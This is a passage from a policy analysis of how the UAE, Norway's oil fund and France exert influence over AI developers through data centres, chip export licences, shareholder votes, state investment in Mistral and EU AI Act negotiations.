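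In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The government is now revising its plans as a result, according to six people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said that the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

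The first phase is going ahead at its original site, with extra protection. Its first 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus, were due to start operating in 2026. In October an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work had "never stopped", and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described those 200 MW as almost finished.

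### Chips on licence

OpenAI can't use a data centre in the UAE without chips, and exporters need an American licence to send the most advanced ones there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 must meet security and reporting requirements, and the department monitors its compliance. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) urged the department to publish these requirements so that companies would know what to build for. He also estimated that 1 GW of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips, which gives a way to compare the authorisation with the data-centre plans.

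| | Capacity | Chips, at 500,000 per GW |
|---|---|---|
| G42's authorisation of November 2025 | about 70 MW | 35,000 |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 100,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 500,000 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2,500,000 |

The chips authorised for G42 would fill about a third of the part of the campus that was almost finished in October. The rest needs further licences, either for G42 or for an American operator such as Oracle. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cited earlier reports of a deal for as many as 500,000 advanced chips a year, which would be enough for one new gigawatt each year. Reuters' account from September 2026 does not give the number of chips delivered, and the delays it considers are those caused by missiles.

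Microsoft has its own licences. The Biden administration let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s. Microsoft counts in A100s, and one GB300 is as powerful as several of them. G42's authorisation is therefore for much more computing power, though Microsoft's figures look larger.

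Trump's officials set out a framework for hundreds of thousands of chips in May, but the licences came slowly. Microsoft waited until September, by which time it had almost run out of computing capacity in the UAE, Smith told Semafor. G42 waited two months longer. The Associated Press noted in *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) that Trump had also said Nvidia's best chips would not leave the United States. Emirati planners therefore could not be sure what the US government would allow next.

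This uncertainty gives the American government lasting influence. It cannot easily recover chips that are already in Abu Dhabi, but newer chips overtake them within a few years, and each generation needs new licences. To get access, the UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. By the four questions, this is the clearest case of leverage so far. Washington owned no share in G42, but it had the right to refuse licences, used that right to make the UAE wait, and got security changes that the UAE had little other reason to make.

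### What a host state could do to a developer

Because the data centres are on its territory, the UAE could cut their power, delay permits, seize the servers or demand access to what is stored on them. It would not need a contractual right to do so, because it has its own police and courts. No public report describes the UAE doing or threatening any of this to Microsoft or OpenAI.

The quickest way for the UAE to put pressure on a developer would be to cut the power. Abu Dhabi's electricity companies belong to the state, and models running at the site would stop within minutes. The harm to the developer would depend on its other sites. Suppose it has 5 GW of compute worldwide (an invented figure). If it lost 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, it would lose 4% of its capacity and could move the most urgent work elsewhere. If it lost a full gigawatt, it would lose 20%, which could delay the training of a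 new model or force it to limit how much customers use the existing ones. The UAE's threat therefore becomes stronger as the campus grows, unless the developer's other sites grow as fast.

Cutting the power would also hurt the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that Stargate UAE would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. Turning off the site would interrupt those services and leave G42 with idle buildings.

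The Iranian attacks give some idea of the effects of losing Gulf data centres. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes, which is serious for local customers. But a company with most of its data centres elsewhere can keep developing and selling its products, and no AI developer is known to have postponed a model because of the damage.

Pressure applied through slow permits would be easier to deny. After the attacks, officials have to decide where the later data centres go, which parts lie underground and what air defences they get. They could approve these plans in a week or in six months, and a developer would struggle to prove that a delay was political. This could give the UAE influence over how fast a developer expands in the country, but it would have little influence over a model that the developer can already run in Texas.

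Seizing the servers would immediately give the UAE a lot of computing power, but it would also end the country's supply of American chips and endanger the security relationship it relies on. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The UAE needs American help against missiles, so it has strong reasons not to take American companies' computers.

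A demand for access is the most worrying for AI safety, because it could happen quietly. To run a model at a site, the operator has to load its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. Because OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, they can encrypt the weights, keep the keys outside the country and watch for unusual activity. These measures make theft harder, but someone with long physical access to the machines may get around them. The surest protection is to keep the most dangerous models out of the country and serve Emirati users from data centres elsewhere.

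A host state can affect a release decision simply because models hosted there might be stolen. A developer whose safety framework requires strong protection against theft might withhold a model from Abu Dhabi and release it everywhere else, even if the UAE had asked for nothing. The issue already extends beyond OpenAI, since Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it used its chips in the UAE to provide models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A site that only runs finished models may still hold weights worth stealing, although Dario Amodei's objection to Gulf data centres was to large training clusters.

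A host state would have a hard time making a developer more cautious. Suppose the Emirati government decided that a new OpenAI model made cyberattacks too easy. It could ban the model at home and refuse to let the campus run it. OpenAI could still release the model elsewhere, and people there could use it to attack Emirati companies. To stop the release, the UAE would have to threaten a loss so large that OpenAI preferred to wait, and losing 200 MW of data-centre capacity is probably not large enough.

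As a customer, the UAE also has reason to want early access to models. On November 2, 2026, the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production, logistics and trading, as UA.News reported in *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed further agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and public administration. An oil company has good reason to ask whether a model makes mistakes in planning a well, but less reason to ask for a delay because the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

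### Emirati money and American chip policy

Emirati money seems to have had more effect on the American government than on the developers. In the public part of the bargain, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States, and Washington agreed to sell it chips. On the day the Commerce Department authorised G42's chip purchase, the Emirati ambassador mentioned the approval alongside Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The money was an announced term of the bargain, so there is little doubt that it mattered.

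The dispute is over money that went to the president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family. On May 1, 2025, two weeks before the governments unveiled the campus, it announced that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token backed by dollars or safe assets such as government debt, and its issuer normally keeps the interest earned on those reserves. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

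The New York Times reported in September 2025 that the chip and stablecoin talks had overlapped in time and involved some of the same people. It found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. Early in 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had also agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied that the sale had anything to do with chips, the White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump said he had not known about the sale.

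The timing and the sums are good reasons for suspicion, but there are other strong explanations for the chip policy. The Trump administration wanted Emirati investment and feared that the Gulf would otherwise buy Chinese technology. The Biden administration, which had no such business ties, had already licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, although in smaller numbers. G42 still had to wait six months after the campus announcement for an authorisation that covered only 7% of the chips for Stargate UAE. The payments may still have made officials more willing to agree, but showing that would take testimony or internal messages.

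Even if an exchange were proven, the UAE's influence would be over chip exports. It would determine how many chips reach Abu Dhabi, and therefore which models can run there, but not what OpenAI tests before a launch.

### One fund, three rivals

Through MGX, Abu Dhabi owns stakes in AI developers as well as in data centres. In January 2026, MGX joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, which later merged with SpaceX. In March it co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company. It also owns part of Anthropic, closed a $49 billion fund in 2026, and has a computing venture in France.

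A shared owner could in theory help rivals slow down together. Suppose a fund owns 2% of each of three developers, and one of them loses $60 billion in value through a delay while the other two gain $60 billion between them. The fund could support the delay without losing money. It could also tell each developer that it was asking the others for the same precautions.

MGX lacks the means to do this. It has perhaps 1.4% of the votes at Anthropic, and at OpenAI a foundation appoints the directors. American competition law largely prevents one investor from having directors on the boards of competing companies. If rivals agreed through a shared investor to delay products, their agreement might count as an illegal cartel. The developers would also have to trust MGX with their plans, even though it owns part of their competitors.

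The UAE's money is not scarce enough to make up for this. MGX plans to invest around $10 billion a year, while AI companies had already raised $416.6 billion in 2026 when the fund closed, according to NDTV. MGX's yearly investment is about 2.4% of that. If MGX offered one developer the full $10 billion on condition that it ran more tests, the developer could probably raise the money elsewhere.

The new fund also constrains Abu Dhabi a little. Its investors include pension funds, other large institutions and regional sovereign wealth funds, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. They joined to make money, and they could object if MGX gave up returns to serve Emirati policy, whether that policy was cautious or harmful.

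Hedging explains the portfolio better than coordination does. Gulf News reported that MGX's directors, at their October 2026 review, noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, and faster growth in SpaceX's income from leasing computing capacity. Abu Dhabi has shares in all three, so it profits whichever developer wins the most customers, and its data centres can earn money from any of them.

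## Norway's oil fund and shareholder votes on AI

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund, is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Abu Dhabi's funds bought large stakes in a few private developers, but the Norwegian fund spreads about $2.3 trillion over thousands of companies, nearly all of them listed, and relies on the rights that any shareholder has. Few investors publish as much about how they vote or what they expect of companies that develop AI, so the fund's record should show whether those rights can change how a developer tests and releases its models.

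Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, runs the fund. NBIM's task is to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, and to manage the money responsibly within that aim, according to its *Responsible investment 2025*. The fund's stakes in individual companies are small. It held about 1.35% of Microsoft, worth around $50 billion, according to Skjeseth (2025) in *Norway*. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so the fund indirectly owned about 0.36% of OpenAI but had no vote there.

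### What the fund asks for

The fund's chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, set out its position on AI in *Responsible artificial intelligence* (2023). They hold boards accountable for AI and ask companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. They also want regular independent audits and additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks. A developer that met these expectations might well have to change how it tests its models, but the position doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company should hold a model back.

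NBIM sent its view to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024) reports that a fund official said boards still had a lot to learn about AI. She named no companies, and the fund's meetings with boards are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether those meetings led any director to ask for another test. The fund also wants companies to use AI to make money. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, called companies that would not engage with AI "complete morons" in Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023).

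The fund's votes are easier to check because, since 2021, it has published how it intends to vote five days before each meeting, with a reason whenever it opposes the board (NBIM's *Voting review first half 2024*). This gives other investors time to follow its lead. The fund opposed the board on only 5% of proposals in 2025, according to NBIM's *Our voting*. IPE (2026) reported that the fund backed 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability that year, down from 160 in 2024.

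### Requests for reports

Shareholders cannot give directors orders, so they usually phrase their proposals as requests, which the board can decline even if a majority votes for them. Companies can also often keep proposals about ordinary business, such as the date of a product launch, off the ballot. Most AI proposals that reach a vote ask for a report.

The table compares the fund's votes with the overall results at Microsoft in 2024 and 2025 and at Alphabet in 2026. The fund's votes come from NBIM's records for those years. The overall results come from Stewart and Meng's *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025), PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

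| Meeting | Request | Fund's vote | All votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of data for AI | Against | 36% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether its checks stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Against | 26% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For | 9% |
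| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on risks to customers' data, including misuse by governments | For | 6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 4% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on the use of outside data to develop AI | Against | 12% |

None of these proposals would have bound a release decision. The charter change came closest, because it would have given a committee of directors formal responsibility for overseeing how Alphabet develops and deploys AI. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group that filed the proposal with two partners, argued that Alphabet's board had eliminated clear accountability for the risks. NBIM voted against the proposal, saying that Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in managing or reporting those risks. That vote is hard to reconcile with the fund's own emphasis on accountable boards, unless the fund was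 satisfied with Alphabet's new Risk and Compliance Committee.

Alphabet had set up that committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal. The committee is the closest thing in this record to a change won by investors, because shareholders had already voted on a similar request in 2024, with 7% in favor. But the timing doesn't prove that investors caused the change, and the committee met only once in 2025.

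At Meta's shareholder meeting in May 2026, NBIM backed a request for the board to oversee and report on a data protection assessment of the company's chatbots, and opposed a request for a report on the use of outside data to develop AI. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) reported about 27% support for an AI proposal at that meeting. Outside shareholders hold so few of Meta's votes that more than four-fifths of those votes would have had to be in favour to reach that level, so the figure may be the result for a more popular proposal on equal voting rights.

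NBIM had earlier backed an independent study of the risks of Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition. In May 2024 Amazon's shareholders rejected all 14 outside proposals, according to Bensinger's *Amazon.com investors reject all 14 outside proposals at meeting*. One of them, for a board committee on AI and human rights, got 10% of the vote. The 2026 ballot had four shareholder proposals, none of them on AI governance, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc*. Amazon had tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* found that none of them went to a vote.

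The fund itself would probably vote against a proposal to delay a dangerous model, the kind of proposal that would affect a release most directly. NBIM's guidelines rule out support for proposals that appear to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods.

### Founders with a majority of the votes

The founders of Meta and Alphabet own special shares with ten votes each. If all insiders vote against a proposal, its total support equals its support among independent shareholders multiplied by their share of the votes cast. At Meta in 2024, a request for a report on AI misinformation won 54% of independent shareholders' votes but only 17% of all votes, by Stewart and Meng's count. If the insiders all voted against it, independent shareholders cast about 31% of the votes (17 divided by 54).

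| Outside votes in favour | Share of all votes, if outsiders cast 31% |
|---|---|
| 54% | 17% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even if all outside shareholders at Alphabet had voted together, they would have lost by more than two to one. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, which also lets them block changes to the voting rules. In June 2026 the fund supported a proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31% of all votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it got about 96% of the votes outside the founders' class of shares, assuming that the whole class voted with the board. Anthropic's co-founders have similar protection through their special share.

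Microsoft has no controlling founder, and AI proposals fail there too. Of the 15 AI proposals that Stewart and Meng examined at American companies, BlackRock backed one, and Vanguard and State Street, two other giant fund managers, backed none. The 15 European managers in the study backed 77% on average. NBIM was among the three least supportive of them, backing between 40% and 60%. Of the proposals in the first table, the one on data sourcing at Microsoft came closest to passing, with 36% support. NBIM opposed it, but its vote would have raised support to only perhaps 38%.

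### When selling costs too much

An investor that keeps losing votes can sell its shares. For two decades the fund sold shares partly on ethical grounds. A Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions to the central bank's board. The board usually agreed, and the council then published its reasons. The grounds included certain weapons and serious human rights violations. The council could have recommended excluding a company over a reckless AI release only if it judged that the release fell under one of the grounds.

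In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were used in Gaza. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister, feared that the decision would set a "template" for divesting from technology companies that worked for Israel. The holdings at risk of sale were worth as much as $230 billion, about 11% of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

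On November 4, 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 in favor of changing the ethics rules, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported, and the government suspended ethical exclusions during a review. Stoltenberg explained that the suspension would spare the fund from having to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reported that he had told parliament the seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares.

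The immediate issue was Israel, although NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* also lists AI among the reasons exclusions of large technology companies were becoming more likely. The suspension shows that having a lot invested in a company weakens a threat to sell its shares, though it doesn't prove that Norway would ignore a danger from AI. The fund could give up Caterpillar at little cost, but when applying the same principle could have meant selling its most valuable holdings, parliament acted before the council could recommend it. A developer owned by one of those companies now has good reason to doubt that Norway would sell its shares in the parent company because of a release.

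Norway is also exposed to pressure from the American government. The Trump administration had protested about Caterpillar, and more than half of the fund's money is invested in the United States. The Norwegian government denied that fear of upsetting Washington was the reason for the suspension, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. But the government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warned that others might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react to it. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending, so such a reaction could affect the national budget.

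During the suspension, the council could no longer recommend exclusions, and the fund made no ethical divestments. The review committee delivered its report on October 15, 2026. It recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported furious criticism of the committee's proposal to let the fund invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons. The government plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027. If it follows the committee, it will rely more on NBIM, which usually tries to influence companies by voting and talking with them.

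### The case for a patient shareholder

The best argument for the Norwegian method is that an investor with shares in nearly everything also owns part of the companies that an unsafe model would harm. Suppose that delaying a model lowers Microsoft's value by $100 billion. The fund owns 1.35% of the shares, so it loses $1.35 billion. If its whole share portfolio is worth $1.5 trillion, a cyberattack that lowers the portfolio's value by 0.1% costs it $1.5 billion. The fund should therefore prefer the delay if the delay is certain to prevent the attack. An investor who owns only Microsoft shares would not have this reason to prefer it.

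The argument is weaker for a slowdown across the whole industry. Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, make up more than 20% of the fund's share portfolio. If shares in all ten fell by 10%, the portfolio would lose at least 2%, or $30 billion in this example. The fund would then need to expect a much larger disaster to gain from the delay.

Supporters can also point to coalitions, because a small investor's request carries more weight when others join it. More than 40 investors backed the 2026 proposal on Alphabet's handling of customer data. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that they directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. One of the organisers called NBIM's support a significant boost, though the investors did not expect to win and hoped mainly to prompt a review. The proposal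 got 6% of all votes, and an estimated 18.5% excluding the founders' class of shares. Support for a separate proposal, which requested a report on AI misinformation at Alphabet, fell from 18% in 2024 to 9% in 2026, despite the fund's vote in favour.

Votes on directors could put more pressure on a developer, since directors care about their re-election. NBIM voted against Satya Nadella's seat on Microsoft's board in 2024 and 2025, but only because he is both chairman and chief executive. It withheld its vote from one Meta director in 2026 because it thought he had too little time for the job. At the same round of meetings it supported Page, Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, whose votes defeat most of the proposals it backs. It did not give the safety of an AI model as a reason for opposing a director at any of these meetings. The fund already has the right to vote against directors after a reckless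 release and to publish its reason five days before the meeting.

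## France, Mistral and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Unlike Norway, which owns small stakes in foreign technology groups, France invests in a developer at home, buys its products and helps write the law that applies to it. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded that developer, Mistral AI, in Paris in 2023, and it publishes many of its models as open weights. Bpifrance, the state's investment bank, bought shares in Mistral in June 2023. In November, the French government tried to keep binding duties on models like Mistral's out of the EU's AI Act. France might well have done the same without the shares, although the sequence fits a common argument against state ownership, that a state ends up defending companies it partly owns.

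### What France owns and buys

Bpifrance has joined at least three of Mistral's funding rounds: the first in 2023, the round that ASML led in 2025 (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025) and the latest one (Tech.eu, *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI*, 2026).

| Round | Raised | Valuation afterwards | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
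| June 2023 | €105 million | – | Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung, with two co-leads |

The size of Bpifrance's stake in Mistral is not public. According to Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA*, before the latest round the founders owned about 35.5% of the company, and its first French investors, including Bpifrance, together owned just over 27%. The new shares make up about 14% of the company, so if those investors bought none of them, their combined stake would now be about 23%.

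Bpifrance is not known to have a board seat, veto or special information right at Mistral. ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for 11%, got a seat for its finance chief on Mistral's strategic committee. The French state seems to rely on informal contacts. When the press reported in 2025 that Apple had held talks with Mistral, the president's office and the French embassy in Washington asked Mistral whether this was true. Mistral assured them that there had been no talks "at the highest level". Two advisers described the exchange to Politico's Océane Herrero, whose investigation appeared in Bulgarian as *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI* (2026). The president's staff had apparently received no advance notice through Bpifrance's shareholding.

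A parliamentary inquiry wants the state to have firmer rights over Mistral. Its July 2026 report, Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), recommended that the state own at least 5% of the company, with specific powers, according to ChannelNews' *Zoom sur la dépendance numérique de la France*. The report led to headlines about a golden share. At the latest valuation, 5% would cost about €1 billion. The aim is to prevent a foreign takeover, as Univers Freebox's *Cloud : un rapport appelle à stopper les nouveaux data centers américains* explains. The government does not have to follow the recommendation, and France can already block many takeovers by non-EU buyers because its investment-screening law covers AI. A golden share that applied only to a sale of the company would give the state no say over a model's release.

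The state is also a customer. Mistral's clients include the national employment agency and Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial institution that co-owns Bpifrance with the state, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour le patron de Mistral AI, l’Europe doit soutenir ses pépites*. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models.

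President Emmanuel Macron has helped Mistral find other customers. When Nvidia and Mistral were planning a computing service in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies. Huang recounted on stage that Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales then said they were interested. The state owns all of SNCF, the railway company, and large stakes in Orange and Thales, so these shareholdings may have helped Mistral more than Bpifrance's money did.

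Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX also plan a 1.4 GW data-centre campus near Paris. Construction was due to start in the second half of 2026 and the campus was due to be operating by 2028, according to TechRounder's *How Europe is building its own AI stack*. Mistral itself aims to have 200 MW by the end of 2027, so the campus would give it access to far more compute than it could soon build alone.

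### The dispute of 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. It barely covered large models that companies can adapt to many tasks, now called foundation models or general-purpose models. In the first half of 2022, France chaired the Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws, and circulated a draft that extended several of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI.

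Cédric O, an early supporter of Macron, was France's secretary of state for digital affairs for most of that time. He left office in May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament wanted stricter rules. In June 2023 it voted to make developers of foundation models test for foreseeable risks and reduce them before release, even if they gave the model away under an open licence. Cédric O lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules, and some legislators accused him of a conflict of interest. Herrero recounts that Thierry Breton, the EU's French commissioner for the internal market, said Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest.

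At a technical meeting of the Council on November 9, France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

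The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Euractiv (2023) and Reuters obtained. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish data sheets about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. The commitments would bind the companies that signed up, but there would be no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

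The governments mainly argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself (Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). This argument is reasonable for recruitment software, where the employer decides how to use the model. It works less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the user does not intend to obey the law and only the developer can test the model before release. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model also cannot easily correct the model's faults.

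The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Binding for every foundation model | Codes of conduct | Binding documentation for general-purpose models, plus tests, risk reduction and security for those with "systemic risk" |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
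| Open models | No exemption | No binding duties | Exempt from some documentation, unless they have systemic risk |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the model's parameters times the tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. At the time, few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 were thought to have exceeded the threshold. France had failed to prevent binding duties, but the strictest ones applied first to Mistral's American rivals.

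Macron criticised the compromise within days, but France approved the Act with the other governments in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment. Several members of the European Parliament complained, because Mistral's supporters had argued that Europe needed lighter rules to be independent of American companies.

### The code of practice and the delay

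The final Act still lets a developer follow a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties, but unlike the codes France had wanted, this one is backed by fines. On July 3, 2025, Mensch joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking the Commission to postpone parts of the Act by two years, including the duties on general-purpose models that were due to start in August. The Commission refused to postpone those duties. A week after the letter, Mistral said it would sign the code.

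Mistral's wish to delay the duties was compatible with its decision to sign the code. Once the duties were coming, the code offered a predictable way to comply. Signing also set Mistral apart from Meta, which refused.

In November 2025 France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The EU later agreed to postpone those rules but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Such a delay helps Mistral indirectly, because its industrial customers have more time before the strict rules apply to them. But if France had been acting mainly to protect its shares in Mistral, it would have had more reason to oppose the duties that apply to the company itself. In May 2026 Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that Europe had heavier regulation and a fragmented market, though his main complaint was that European customers were adopting AI too slowly.

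### Did the shares matter?

France took Mistral's side. In 2024 The Japan Times' *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ sets sights on tech giants in U.S* reported that the government had singled out the company as its best hope and had lobbied EU policymakers to help it succeed. Mensch and O both sat on an expert committee that the prime minister's office set up in 2023 to advise on AI strategy. France had proposed duties on general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed, and then opposed them in 2023. General doubts about the Act therefore cannot fully explain the reversal, although ChatGPT's success had meanwhile changed the debate for everyone.

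But a government can favour a company without trying to protect an investment in it. In November 2023 Bpifrance could have lost at most what it had put into a €105 million funding round, a trivial amount for a government that spends hundreds of billions of euros a year. Germany also opposed the duties, on behalf of Aleph Alpha, in which the federal government is not known to have owned shares, and Italy opposed them without having a developer of similar prominence.

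Jobs are a weak explanation too. Mistral had only about 1,000 employees by 2026 and far fewer in 2023, so any concern about jobs must have been about future ones.

The wish for technological independence explains more. Arnaud Caudoux, Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, told Herrero that the bank had been well aware of the sovereignty issues when it invested. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale that digital sovereignty had guided her work. The motive has grown stronger since June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its most powerful models for two weeks, which revived European fears of dependence, according to Actualno's *Ако изкуственият интелект в Европа се свежда до "Мистрал", загубени сме!*. If France bought the shares and fought the duties for the same reason, its investment need not have caused its opposition to the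 duties.

The stake could matter more in future because there is now more to lose. At a valuation of €21 billion, a 10% fall costs the owner of each 1% stake €21 million. Yet French officials have not become more protective as the value has risen. In 2026 the economy minister, Roland Lescure, said Europe would be lost if its AI amounted only to Mistral. In November Macron said AI should go through audits and certification in advance, roughly as toys do, according to Focus' *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*. His government had resisted something close to this three years earlier. He praised Mistral in the same remarks but did not say it should go first.

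The EU now has a similar conflict of interest. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's latest round. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and can fine Mistral. If Mistral reaches its target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026, the largest fine would be €30 million, or 0.14% of its valuation. The fund could easily absorb its share of that loss. The conflict would be stronger if the Commission were deciding whether to order Mistral to restrict or withdraw an important model, because that could lower the value of the whole company.

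### What France has obtained on safety

France has a stronger bargaining position with Mistral than the Gulf funds have with Anthropic. It is a customer, a partner in the data centres and a political sponsor. Mensch called its political support "very useful" in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026). France could make its purchases, partnership or political support conditional on tests before release, but there is no public sign that it has.

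INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, is the obvious body to run such tests. The government set it up in January 2025 out of existing public agencies. It has no regulatory powers and no known agreement giving it access to Mistral's models before release. It can test open-weight models after release, but nobody can recall them by then.

France had an unusually good opportunity to influence Mistral's safety framework. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Mistral and several other signatories missed that deadline, but only Mistral had the host government among its shareholders. The EU's code of practice now requires a framework from any signatory whose model has systemic risk. The Act backs that requirement because the EU did not adopt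 France's position in 2023.

France is not known to have sought limits on Mistral's open-weight releases, and it has reasons to want more of them. A ministry or an army can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company can switch it off. The parliamentary inquiry proposed reserving public software contracts for open-source products from 2030, which would reward Mistral for publishing its models.

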